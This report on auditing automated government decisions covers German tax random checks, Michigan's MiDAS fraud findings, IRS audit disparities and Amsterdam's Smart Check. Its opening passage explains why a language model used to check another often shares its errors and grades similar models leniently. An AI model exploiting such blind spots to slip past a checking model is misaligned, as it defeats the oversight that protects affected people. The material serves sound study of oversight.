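A second AI system could re-examine all 200,000 decisions for a small fraction of the cost of human checks. Whether this helps depends on how often it makes the same mistakes as the first. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for the share of cases in which two systems are both wrong. If their error rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, this share is:

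*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) × √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

When a decision can only be an approval or a refusal, two systems that are both wrong also agree, so nobody notices. Suppose that the heating-allowance program is wrong in 3.2 per cent of cases and the checking system in 5 per cent. The results range from excellent to useless:

| Correlation between the errors | Wrong decisions flagged | Wrong decisions missed | Correct decisions flagged |
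|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 6,080 | 320 | 9,680 |
| 0.3 | about 3,800 | about 2,600 | about 7,400 |
| 0.79 (the highest possible here) | 0 | 6,400 | 3,600 |

Research on language models suggests that it is unrealistic to expect different models to make independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had guessed at random among the wrong options. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. When one model graded another, it marked wrong answers as correct if it would have made the same mistake. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models gave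 higher scores to models similar to themselves.

A checker from another company can still make the same mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 openly available models on true and false statements, reading each model's judgement from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. That share rose slightly when the judgements were read another way. The models' accuracy mattered at least as much as whether they came from the same family.

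Adding more models helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge, among other things, whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors overlapped so much that the panel gave about as much information as two independent voters. On one set of questions, the panel was right 90.9 per cent of the time when all nine models agreed. Nine independent voters of the same quality would almost never have all agreed on a wrong answer. Human annotators were more independent of one another than the models were.

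The evidence closest to public decisions comes from Colombia. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions without access to legal texts. Administrative law was among their weakest areas. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of questions, but a vote could not identify which model was right.

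Sometimes every model in a panel gets a question wrong, and then no method of voting or choosing among their answers can produce the right one. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models and found that all of them failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 per cent. The newest models make fewer mistakes than those in any of these studies, but if the pattern that Kim and colleagues found continues, the remaining mistakes will be more alike.

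All of this concerns language models that check other language models. A rule-based program makes different mistakes, so a language model that reads the legislation might well notice that section 3 does not require a heating bill. It will probably miss the problem if the agency gives it the internal manual instead. It also cannot detect an outdated entry if it reads the same register as the program. The agency should give the language model the legislation and, where possible, data from a different source.

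Some shared errors can be detected without knowing the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about pairs of opposite statements, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. An agency could likewise ask in separate runs whether an applicant meets a condition and whether the applicant fails it. This check reveals only contradictions, so it would miss a mistaken rule that two systems both apply consistently.

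A second AI system is therefore best understood as a form of risk-based selection. In the middle row of the table, it flags about 11,200 decisions, of which a third are wrong. Officials can examine these first, or a random sample of them if there are too many. The two systems agree on the other 188,800 decisions, but about 2,600 of those are still wrong, and the agency can learn about these errors only by checking some of the agreed decisions at random. Officials would find about four errors in 300 such checks, provided they decide each case before seeing either system's decision.

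## What have random checks shown in practice?

Germany requires its tax offices to check income tax returns at random, but auditors in three states found that officials had not examined most of the selected returns properly. The US tax authority's random audits are much more thorough than Germany's checks, and they helped researchers explain why it audited Black taxpayers so often. Michigan issued tens of thousands of automated fraud findings against people who had claimed unemployment benefits. Most were wrong, which a few random checks would have revealed within weeks.

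### The German rule

German tax offices use software called a risk management system to check each return for signs that the state may lose revenue, such as an expense claimed for the first time or a figure that differs sharply from last year's. If the software finds nothing, it can issue the assessment without any official reading the return. If it finds something, it produces a notice flagging the point, and an official normally examines only that point. In Bavaria, about 37 per cent of the 5.3 million returns in 2020 produced no notice, according to Bayerischer Oberster Rechnungshof's *Jahresbericht 2022* (2022), the annual report of the state's audit court. Software normally assessed those returns without an official.

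The federal audit office (Bundesrechnungshof) had criticised an early version of this system in its *Bericht nach § 99 der Bundeshaushaltsordnung über den Vollzug der Steuergesetze* (2012). The software mostly compared numbers with fixed limits, so it often could not tell whether an expense was deductible. Of the work-expense cases it had accepted as low-risk, 34 to 100 per cent contained implausible claims, depending on the type of expense. In 80 to 90 per cent of cases, tax offices granted the tax reduction for household services and tradespeople's work without checking whether the conditions were met.

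In 2016 the German parliament set minimum conditions for these systems in section 88(5) of the Fiscal Code. One condition is that officials fully examine a sufficient number of randomly selected cases. The software selects these cases regardless of apparent risk and sends them to an official before the assessment is issued. Taxpayers therefore cannot be sure that a return without warning signs will go unexamined, and the tax administration can learn which risks the software misses.

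The law does not define "sufficient". It also requires a regular review of whether the system meets its aims but sets no interval. The federal audit office (Bundesrechnungshof) had asked in its *Bericht an den Finanzausschuss des Deutschen Bundestages* (2015) for fixed intervals and for criteria to measure success.

### Defects in 293 of 488 cases

Rhineland-Palatinate originally selected 3 per cent of tax returns at random for full examination. From the 2018 tax year it cut the rate to 2 per cent, the same as in the other states. With more than 1.3 million assessments a year, that still means about 26,000 full examinations, far more than an agency needs to estimate its error rate precisely.

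The quality of the examinations was a bigger problem than their number. The state audit court of Rhineland-Palatinate found defects in 293 of 488 randomly selected assessments from four tax offices, or 60 per cent (Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz, *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuerveranlagung*, 2020). Officials had examined these cases no more broadly or deeply than cases where they only had to deal with individual notices.

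The court counted an assessment as defective if an official had misapplied the law in a way that did or could affect the tax, or had not inquired enough into the facts. The 60 per cent may therefore include tax bills that were correct. For example, a taxpayer whose large travel claim nobody questioned may have been entitled to the full amount. Insufficient inquiry is still a serious defect in a random check, even if the bill was correct, because the check cannot show that a claim was right if nobody looked into it.

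Some of the defects did cost money. The offices had set tax more than €184,000 too low in some cases and almost €9,000 too high in others, a net loss of about €175,000. About 95 per cent of the errors by value favoured the taxpayer, and complaints would hardly ever reveal such errors. The offices had also not sufficiently examined €2.1 million in income and deductions.

German taxpayers now keep most of their receipts and send them in only on request, so a full examination often requires a letter or a phone call. Officials made such inquiries in only one case in five. When claims looked doubtful, they skipped even simple checks, such as the distance between home and workplace or the number of working days in a year.

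The state tax office replied that it had since trained its staff, explaining that random cases serve quality control and should be examined whatever the sums involved. Most of the 488 assessments dated from before this training, and officials were now changing more returns, which the tax office took as a sign of improvement. It also agreed to review its instructions on how thorough an examination should be. The court had asked for explicit rules that officials should request the necessary documents, write down their legal reasoning, and not accept a claim merely because it seemed "credible and plausible".

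If the four offices were typical, the old 3 per cent rate produced about 39,000 random examinations a year, of which about 15,600 were free of defects. A 2 per cent rate would produce 26,000 defect-free examinations if all were done properly. The cut could therefore have improved the checks if the tax office had used the time it saved to examine the remaining cases fully.

### The same result in Bavaria and Berlin

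Bavaria's audit court, the Bayerischer Oberster Rechnungshof, had already found much the same at six tax offices. Its *Jahresbericht 2018* (2018) covers self-employed people and small businesses that calculate their profit from income and expenses. In 61 per cent of the randomly selected cases, officials had not carried out the required intensive examination. They usually looked at the profit statement that taxpayers had sent on paper and seldom asked for more.

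The Rechnungshof von Berlin's *Jahresbericht 2019* (2019) describes an audit of employees' tax returns at two Berlin tax offices. The auditors objected to 85 of the 115 random cases they examined, because the official had not looked at the whole return or had not commented adequately on the result. One machine operator had claimed travel costs for 395 working days in a year. The software had marked the case for a full examination, but the tax office accepted the claim.

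| State and year of report | Who examined the random cases | Cases | Share with defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bavaria, 2018 | Audit court | Business returns at six offices | 61% |
| Berlin, 2019 | Audit court | 115 | 74% |
| Rhineland-Palatinate, 2020 | Audit court | 488 | 60% |
| Bavaria, 2022 | The tax administration's own inspectors | 349 | 34% |
| Bavaria, 2022 | Audit court | 20 | 80% |

The percentages are not strictly comparable, because the auditors looked at different kinds of return and did not all define defects the same way. The 20 cases in the last row, from an audit of maintenance payments, are too few for a reliable rate. Still, even the tax administration's inspectors objected to a third of the cases they checked.

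Requiring a supervisor to approve every random case did not solve the problem in Berlin, where supervisors had approved the 85 cases that the auditors later criticised. Rhineland-Palatinate's court nevertheless recommended involving supervisors in that state. The Berlin result suggests that this helps only if the supervisor opens the file and has time to read it.

Officials had understandable reasons for working quickly. The risk management system is supposed to save labour, and officials who use it get used to checking only individual points. In a random case, the same official has to check the whole return, often without extra time. Bavaria's court attributed missing inquiries in business cases to a lack of time. The federal audit office recalled that, before 2006, several tax offices had cleared backlogs on "wave-through days", when they did not check certain groups of returns at all.

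### A sample of automated assessments

The Berlin auditors also sampled assessments that software had already issued on its own, which the statutory check does not do. They objected to 51 of the 121 assessments, or 42 per cent, because the state might have lost tax. The margin of error for a sample of this size is about 9 percentage points either way. As in the other audits, an objection did not always mean that the tax was wrong.

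In about half of these 51 cases, the fault began with an official in an earlier year. Once an official has dealt with a notice about a figure, the software treats the figure as verified and uses it as the baseline for the next year's return. If the official did not actually check the figure, nothing prompts the software to flag it again.

For years, a shop assistant claimed a commute of 50 kilometres on 245 days a year. In the assessment for 2012, the software flagged the distance for an official to check, and the official noted "checked with Maps". The software did not flag it for 2013, and it assessed her without an official for 2014 and 2015. The tax office noticed only with the 2016 return that she had moved in 2013 to another branch, which was one kilometre away according to the new information. She had received more than €10,000 in deductions she was not entitled to.

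The other half had causes that officials could not have prevented, such as wrong or incomplete entries by taxpayers and information that the form did not capture in a way the software could read. The auditors sent the Berlin finance ministry a list of these causes with proposals for correcting them, and the ministry promised to investigate. A sample of 121 cases thus produced specific suggestions for improving the software. The 2,465 random cases at the same two offices were also supposed to produce such suggestions.

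### What happened after the audits

The later history is best documented in Bavaria. In 2018 the finance ministry agreed that random cases needed intensive examination and promised better internal measures. Four years later the audit court concluded that raising officials' awareness had failed to improve the work. It recommended looking at North Rhine-Westphalia, where some tax offices give random cases to separate quality-assurance units. A working group of the federal and state tax administrations had reported that these units examined the cases meticulously and made valuable suggestions for adjusting the risk software.

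Bayerischer Oberster Rechnungshof's *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuer* (2025) reports that the ministry decided against such units in November 2022 because it had no evidence from across the states that they improved quality. The audit court pointed out that no such evidence could exist, since only North Rhine-Westphalia had these units. In 2023 the state parliament's budget committee asked for concrete measures. The ministry answered in November 2024 that it had discussed random cases at a managers' conference and in several training courses.

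The court then said the ministry had largely addressed its concerns. This is surprising, because the court had judged training a failed remedy in 2022, and the follow-up contains no new measurement of how well officials examine random cases. Repeating the inspections that produced the 34 per cent figure would show whether anything had changed.

### Michigan's fraud findings

In Germany, a fully automated tax assessment usually accepts what the taxpayer declared. Michigan automated the much more dangerous decision of whether someone claiming unemployment benefits had committed fraud. From October 2013, its Unemployment Insurance Agency used a system called MiDAS to compare claims with information from employers and make that decision where the two differed. Claimants found to have committed fraud had to repay the benefits and pay a penalty of up to four times the amount.

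The federal appeals court described the procedure in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), relying on the claimants' allegations. The software sent a multiple-choice questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer used. If no answer arrived within ten days, it treated the discrepancy as fraud. It also sometimes averaged a person's earnings over a longer period, as Robodebt did.

The agency stopped issuing fraud findings by software alone in August 2015, after claimants and a trade union had sued, and then reviewed the old cases. The familiar error rate of 93 per cent comes from its first results, in which it reversed 20,965 of 22,427 automated findings. By 2017 it had reviewed 40,195 findings, and the error rate for this larger group was 85 per cent. An error here means that the agency withdrew the finding of fraud. Some of the claimants in these cases may still have been overpaid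 because of an honest mistake.

The agency had also reviewed 22,589 findings in which an official had taken some part, and 44 per cent of those were wrong. Human involvement was associated with a much lower error rate, though the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways. Even the lower rate is unacceptable in a procedure that accuses people of fraud.

A few random checks would have been enough to expose the errors in the automated findings. If 85 per cent of findings were wrong, two checks would have had a 98 per cent chance of including at least one error. One error might be bad luck, but 20 checks would have had a better than nine in ten chance of revealing at least 15 errors. If only half of all findings had been wrong, a sample of 20 would include that many errors about 2 per cent of the time. The agency issued an average of about 1,800 automated findings a month, so in the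 first month a 1 per cent sample would have contained 18 cases, about 15 of them wrong.

The checkers would have had to ask someone for information, which officials in Rhineland-Palatinate mostly did not do. A MiDAS file showed a discrepancy and no reply, so an official who reread only the file would have seen that the software had followed its rules and might well have confirmed the finding. A phone call to the claimant or employer would often have settled the matter.

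### Race and tax audits in the United States

The IRS uses software to select tax returns for audit. Its research programme of thorough random examinations, which Henderson and colleagues also used for their simulation, shows what an agency can learn from such checks. This isn't a case of fully automated decisions, because the software doesn't decide how much tax anyone owes.

In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (2023), Elzayn, Smith and colleagues examined how the IRS's selection of taxpayers for audit differed by race. The IRS does not ask taxpayers their race, so they estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from first name, surname and neighbourhood. They used this method on about 148 million returns for 2014 and about 780,000 audits. Such estimates are often wrong about individuals, so they calculated the difference in audit rates in two ways,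 one likely to understate it and one likely to overstate it. By these calculations, the IRS audited Black taxpayers at between 2.9 and 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers.

This figure came from the ordinary audits, not the random ones. The random audits also cover returns that looked harmless, so they helped test whether Black taxpayers simply under-reported more.

Most of the disparity arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment for workers on low incomes. Elzayn and colleagues used the random audits to simulate other ways of selecting these claimants. The simulated agency audited Black claimants at a higher rate than others when it chose the returns most likely to contain some error, or looked only for wrongly claimed credits, but not when it chose the returns with the most under-reported tax.

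An agency's aim can change which returns it audits. Suppose one taxpayer has only wages and claims a credit for a child, with an 80 per cent chance that the claim is $2,000 too high. Another runs a small business, with a 40 per cent chance of having hidden $10,000 in tax. An agency that wants as few fruitless audits as possible would select the first return, while one that wants to recover the most tax would select the second, because the expected amount is $4,000 instead of $1,600. The first audit is also cheaper, since the IRS can conduct it by post, while a business audit takes a more experienced examiner. The disparity could therefore arise even if nobody programmed the software to consider race.

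In May 2023 the IRS commissioner, Daniel Werfel, told the US Senate that the agency's initial findings supported the conclusion that Black taxpayers might be audited at higher rates than expected. In September he announced that the IRS would substantially reduce postal audits focused on the Earned Income Tax Credit and certain other credits, and was changing how it selected them. Measuring any resulting fall in the disparity requires repeating the same comparison on later returns.

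### Using the results

The IRS research depended on detailed results that could be analysed years later, which German tax offices often lacked. In almost 40 per cent of the cases that the Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz examined, the taxpayer's original figures were not correctly recorded, and officials had overwritten some figures without marking the change. Nobody could tell from the data whether the software had missed an error or an official had introduced one.

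The Berlin finance ministry argued, correctly, that a missing comment did not prove that an official had failed to check, but it could not prove that the official had checked either. Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz's *Einteilung von Einkommensteuerfällen in Risikoklassen als Bestandteil des Risikomanagements* (2021) describes a similar problem with the risk class that officials give each taxpayer. Officials had to review these classes but did not have to record a review that changed nothing, so the state tax office could not tell whether an unchanged class had been carefully reviewed or not reviewed at all. The office objected that recording every review would mean considerable extra work, while the court of audit thought that entering the class and the tax year would be enough.

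Even accurate records may not show what caused an error. Rhineland-Palatinate's tax office mainly analysed the average extra tax from random cases. An average of €50 across 1,000 cases could come from one €50,000 mistake, which calls for no change to the software, or from 500 mistakes of €100 each under one faulty rule, which calls for an immediate change. The court therefore wanted the tax office to study enough individual cases in detail.

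The results must also reach someone who can act on them. In Germany, joint working groups of the federal and state tax administrations decide on changes to the risk rules, so a tax office that finds a fault cannot fix the software itself. Michigan's agency could have stopped its automated findings at any time, but took almost two years to do so. At the heating-allowance agency, whoever learns that several wrongful refusals came from the same empty "heating bill" field should have the authority to suspend all such refusals the same day, until a lawyer has compared the program with section 3.

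## What does an audit of the whole system add?

An official who checks a single decision usually takes the agency's rules as given. A system auditor also checks whether those rules match the legislation and whether the program matches the rules, compares results for different groups, and finds out who can change the program. The heating-allowance agency could discover its mistaken rule this way before any tenant complained. Auditors in the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom have mostly found weak supervision of such systems, and Amsterdam's own tests led it to abandon a model that selected welfare applications for investigation. But audits are occasional, auditors depend on what agencies show them, and agencies can often ignore the findings.

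### What single cases do not show

An Australian benefits system became unlawful in April 2022 because its software was not updated when the law changed. Job seekers on income support have to attend appointments and apply for jobs, and those who repeatedly fail to do so can lose the payment. The legislation had said that the authorities "must" impose this penalty at a certain stage unless the person had a reasonable excuse. Parliament changed "must" to "may", which required someone to consider whether cancellation was appropriate in the person's circumstances. An official still decided whether the person had an excuse, but once the official recorded that there was none, the software cancelled the payment. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), this affected 964 people.

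Both agencies had quality checks. Services Australia, which pays the benefit, checked whether decisions followed legislation and policy. Its staff assumed that the automatic cancellations did, so the Ombudsman thought these checks were unlikely to reveal the error. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR), which is responsible for the policy, tested its software against its own "business rules" but could not show that it had also tested the software against the law. Outside lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023 while advising DEWR on something else. An auditor who started from the legislation would have looked for the step where someone considered the person's circumstances and found that it was missing.

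A program can also depart from a rule that is lawful. In 2020, DEWR's IT staff found a fault of this kind that had kept an estimated 1,165 people too long in the phase where penalties apply. In June 2025, the consulting firm Deloitte finished comparing the whole system with DEWR's policy and business rules. It concluded that it could not give assurance about the decisions the system produced in its current form.

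People who review single cases also learn little about who can change a system. The UK tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), pays Child Benefit, which people can generally claim only if they live in the UK. In a 2024 pilot, HMRC used flight data to find claimants who seemed to have been abroad for more than 12 weeks. Experienced staff then checked payroll tax records for signs that the person still worked in the UK, and ruled out 12 per cent of the cases before contacting anyone. For the larger rollout in August 2025, HMRC had to use temporary staff. It considered the payroll check too complicated for them and moved it to the end of the process, after the payments had stopped.

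The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) traces this change to a decision at operational level, made without a formal risk assessment or a single senior official in charge. HMRC suspended payments to more than 8,000 eligible claimants without warning, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud*. The suspensions followed data matching, and it is not clear that software alone decided them. But an official who rechecked one of them would have learned only that the claimant was eligible, not that the agency had moved a safeguard.

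### An audit of the heating allowance

An auditor of the heating allowance, like an official who makes random checks, should begin with the Heating Allowance Act and the court rulings on it, and write down the conditions before opening the agency's manual. The next step is to set the three versions side by side:

| The Act | The manual | The program |
|---|---|---|
| Registered address (section 2) | Registered address | Address in the population register |
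| Low income (section 3) | Household income of €24,000 or less | Household income of €24,000 or less |
| Household bears the cost of heating (section 3) | Applicant states the amount of a heating bill | "Heating bill" field is above zero |

The program matches the manual in every row, but in the last row the manual does not match the Act. The auditor then looks for people who meet the Act's condition but fail the program's, and soon thinks of tenants whose rent includes heating. Other people can meet the program's condition but fail the Act's. For example, someone whose employer pays the heating bill can enter an amount and get the allowance without bearing the cost.

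To confirm the suspicion, the auditor enters an invented household in a test copy of the program. The program refuses the household when the field is empty and approves it when the bill is €1. To estimate how many real people this affects, the auditor searches the year's decisions for refusals in which the empty field was the only failed condition. Suppose there are 1,000, and the auditor phones 50 randomly chosen households from this group. If 20 pay for heating through their rent, the estimate is 400 wrongful refusals, with a margin of error of about 140. This is precise enough to justify suspending all such refusals and reopening the 1,000 cases.

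Finally, the auditor checks the program's change history to find out who added the condition and whether a lawyer approved it. If one programmer could add it alone, other conditions may have the same problem.

Comparing groups would have been a poor way to start this audit. If half of the 200,000 applicants are tenants, the 400 refusals raise the tenants' refusal rate by only 0.4 percentage points, which ordinary differences in income between tenants and owners could easily hide. The effect is very large among tenants whose rent includes heating, but the form has no question about heating, and the auditor thought of this group only by reading the Act. An audit of a learned model may have to start by comparing groups. Such a model may use postcodes even though nobody wrote a condition about them, and a difference in results may be the first sign that it does.

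### Test queries, records and code

How much an auditor can find out depends on the access the agency gives. In the heating-allowance example, an auditor would have found a different part of the answer with each of the three main kinds of access.

| The auditor can use | What this reveals | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Test queries only | An empty field leads to refusal | How many people this affects, and who introduced the rule |
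| Records of decisions | 1,000 refusals had an empty field as their only failed condition | Faults that no applicant has yet triggered |
| Code, data and change history | Every condition, including rare ones, and who added it | Whether the register entries and applicants' statements are true |

Test queries let the agency keep its program secret. But an auditor has to think of the right cases to send, and some questions can't be answered by any number of queries. Suppose one program reads the income limit from an official table that the agency updates every year, while another has €24,000 written into its code. Both give the same answer to every query today. When the limit rises, the second will wrongly refuse people, and only someone who had read the code could have warned the agency.

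Full access creates more work, especially for learned models. *System Cards for AI-Based Automated Decision Systems* (Gursoy and Kakadiaris, 2022) proposes a checklist of 56 criteria for the data, the model, the code and the surrounding system. An audit office with a small technical staff can audit only a few systems a year this way, so it makes sense to use less demanding tests to choose which ones.

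### How explanations can shorten an audit

*XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) examines mathematically whether explanations reduce the number of test queries an auditor needs. In the paper's setting, the auditor cannot see the model but may send it invented cases. For each case, the operator returns the decision and an explanation of an agreed type. The auditor wants to know whether a particular factor, such as the applicant's neighbourhood, ever changes the decision.

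Without explanations, the auditor can send the system pairs of cases that differ only in the factor being tested. If 1 per cent of all possible pairs get different decisions, the auditor needs about 300 random pairs, or 600 queries, for a 95 per cent chance of finding one.

With the right explanation, a single query is enough for a linear model, which multiplies each factor by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Suppose a model calculates

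score = 12 − *r* − 2*u*

where *r* is the monthly rent in hundreds of euros and *u* is the neighbourhood's unemployment rate in per cent. It approves applicants with a score of at least zero. An applicant who pays €900 in a neighbourhood with 4 per cent unemployment scores 12 − 9 − 8 = −5, which means a refusal. The operator's counterfactual explanation names the closest approved case by straight-line distance, which has a rent of €800 and 2 per cent unemployment, because 12 − 8 − 4 = 0.

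The shortest way to change the result is to move each factor in proportion to its weight. Unemployment has twice the weight of rent, so it moves by two units while rent moves by one. If unemployment had no weight, the closest approved case would still have 4 per cent unemployment. The auditor therefore knows after one query that the model counts the neighbourhood, and that it does so for everyone, since a linear model uses the same weights in every case.

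An applicant might prefer an explanation that changes only the rent, which a person can influence. That explanation would be useless for this audit, because it leaves unemployment at 4 per cent and so can't show whether the model uses unemployment.

Yadav and colleagues also studied decision trees, which reach a result through a series of tests, much as a rule-based program does. The explanation lists the tests applied to the case. In the worst case the auditor has to explore the whole tree, but on average far fewer queries were enough. In trees trained on a public dataset about people's incomes, the auditor needed about 10 queries to find out whether gender mattered, while random testing took between 160 and 299. An auditor could use the heating-allowance program's list of conditions in the same way, since one refused tenant's list already includes the "heating bill" field.

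All these results assume that the operator tells the truth. An operator who answers every query from a different, harmless model will escape detection. Yadav and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party could hold the real model and answer the queries instead. An auditor who has some real decisions, for example from applicants' decision letters, can check whether the model being tested reproduces them.

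If the decisions are genuine and only the explanations are false, the auditor has a better chance of detecting the lie. Suppose the operator wants to hide the role of the neighbourhood and claims that the closest approved case has a rent of €400 and 4 per cent unemployment. The model does approve that case, so a first check finds nothing wrong. But the auditor can try cases closer to the applicant, and will eventually find an approved one with lower unemployment and a rent well above €400. This is easy with two factors, but for some complex models it may take too much computation to be practical. Another type of explanation gives a range of cases that supposedly all get the same result. For this type, Yadav and colleagues advise an auditor who expects lies to ignore the explanations and test random pairs of cases.

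The one-query result does not extend to complex models, where auditors would most like a shortcut. The result is a good argument for using simple models and for agreeing on the type of explanation before an audit begins.

### The records an auditor needs

Auditors can examine only what someone has recorded. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, call a system reviewable if its operator keeps the records that others need to assess both individual decisions and the process as a whole. They take the idea from English administrative law, under which courts mostly review how a decision was made rather than its merits. The decision-maker must, for example, consider all relevant information and nothing irrelevant. A reviewer can often check this from the factors the designers chose, the training data and the data in the case, without understanding the model's calculations.

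This is also why Cobbe and colleagues think that explanations of the model are not enough. Many problems start outside it, for instance when an agency uses a model for a purpose it does not suit. Their framework divides the process into four stages with twelve steps. It concentrates on learned models, but most of it applies to a rule-based system as well:

| Stage | Steps | Examples of records for the heating allowance |
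|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | Problem definition, impact assessment, procurement | Why the agency automated the decision, who compared the conditions with the Act, whether the supplier must allow audits |
| Model building | Data collection, pre-processing, training, testing | Where the data came from, how staff treated empty fields, which test cases they ran |
| Decision-making | Deployment, use, consequences | The program version, data and result in each case, and any later correction |
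| Investigation | Audit, disclosure | What auditors found, what the agency changed, what information it released |

The commissioning records are the easiest to neglect, because nobody needs them to run the program. When DEWR drafted the change from "must" to "may", Services Australia asked what it would mean in practice and described a meeting about it as "critically important". Four days later, DEWR noted in an email that Services Australia had identified no impact on its work. Services Australia could not give the Commonwealth Ombudsman any record of how it had considered the question. DEWR's policy staff assumed that its lawyers knew how the automation worked, and the lawyers assumed that the policy staff understood the amendment. A one-page record of who had compared the new wording with the software would probably have exposed this gap.

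Cobbe and colleagues insist that agencies record what actually happens, since daily practice often differs from the manual. They do not want agencies to keep everything, because important facts can be hard to find in huge files and detailed records about vulnerable people are a risk if they leak. An agency should therefore work out who may have to review each step and what that person will need.

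### What national audit offices have found

The Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) covers systems from different areas of government that had a large impact or a high risk. The court tested them against a list of basic requirements that it had developed in 2021 because the government had no such list. One system decides on applications for housing benefit. It pays out automatically if an application meets all the conditions, and otherwise an official reviews the application.

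Only three of the nine systems met all the requirements, one of them the system that decides whether someone is medically fit to drive. Six of the nine organisations did not know which employees had access to the algorithm and its data. Two had outsourced their systems without agreeing who was responsible for what, and one of these could not check for itself whether its software judged the quality of passport photographs correctly. The police did not test for bias in a system that predicts where and when incidents are likely.

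These are mostly failures of control, and they don't show how many decisions were wrong. An algorithm could also meet requirements on access, bias and data protection while applying a condition that isn't in the legislation. To find that condition, someone has to do the line-by-line comparison described above, and auditing nine systems at once leaves limited time for it.

The Swedish National Audit Office closely examined three processes in 2020: parental benefit, income tax and learner's driving permits. It also surveyed 13 agencies, which had issued 121 million fully automated decisions in 2019, none of them with AI. The three agencies it audited worked systematically to keep their IT systems functioning correctly, but did little to check whether the fully automated decisions were right. Some decisions had no clear, readable record of what the software had done. The auditors also told the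 Tax Agency to clarify who was responsible for automated decisions.

Both audits suggest that agencies are better at keeping software running than at finding out whether its results are lawful. The Dutch and Swedish findings are several years old, but the British and Australian cases of 2025 and 2026 involve much the same weakness. In each, staff changed or kept a process without anyone senior examining how it would affect people.

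Auditors also need to know which systems exist. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) counted 433 AI systems, many still experimental, at 70 organisations. The organisations had listed only 5 per cent of the systems in the national register of algorithms, and for more than half they had not weighed the opportunities against the risks. The court also found that organisations had an incentive to classify their systems as low-risk. An audit plan that relies on the organisations' own classifications may therefore miss the systems that most need attention.

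### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to choose which welfare applications to investigate, a choice caseworkers had previously made. The city describes Smart Check in the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry as a tool that helps staff, and officials kept the final decision on every application. Applicants under investigation could still have to hand over bank statements or receive a home visit.

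The city chose a type of machine-learning model that lets people see how it calculates a score. It used 15 factors, such as the applicant's assets and number of registered addresses, and left out gender, nationality and age. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the training data came from 3,400 past investigations. The consulting firm Deloitte and the city's data protection bodies approved the project. A council representing benefit recipients opposed it, arguing that it was disproportionate when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent.

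Before using the model on live cases, the city ran it on recent applications, and investigators re-examined those it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the results for the original model by nationality:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
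| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures show a disadvantage for non-Dutch applicants, and the last shows one for Dutch applicants. The city chose to equalise the second because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It also tested its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do, and found the opposite bias, as they wrongly flagged Dutch applicants and women more often.

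To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. It gave less weight to applicants with a non-Western nationality whose cases had warranted investigation and more to those whose cases had not. For applicants with a Western nationality, it did the opposite. On the test data, the difference between the two groups almost disappeared, but full-time parents fared worse than before.

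From June to August 2023 the model screened all incoming applications. This time it wrongly flagged women 22 per cent more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also led to more investigations, but the share that found a problem hardly changed. In late November the city announced it would shelve the project.

More than half of the training cases had warranted investigation, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7 per cent of recipients, so the model's threshold was probably too low. That would explain the excess of investigations. It is less clear why the bias changed direction. The model had completely replaced the caseworkers, so the city could no longer compare the two on the same applications. If the city had left a random share of applications to caseworkers, it could have seen whether their decisions showed the same new pattern of bias.

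A readable model, expert approval and careful tests before launch did not prevent the failure, but tests on live cases revealed it within months. The journalists' own audit was also limited, because the city could not legally share data on individuals. The city gave Lighthouse Reports the code, ran the journalists' tests itself and sent back totals. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign of manipulation but could not rule it out. The city also could not reproduce some of its own earlier results exactly, because it had not kept good enough records of how it divided the data for training and testing.

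### What happens after an audit

An audit describes a system at one point in time, and systems change. HMRC's pilot had worked well before HMRC moved the payroll check, and DEWR's cancellations were lawful in this respect until the legislation changed. Agencies should repeat the relevant part of an audit whenever the law, the program or a data source changes. HMRC's experience suggests they should also do so when staff change, if the process relies on staff judgement.

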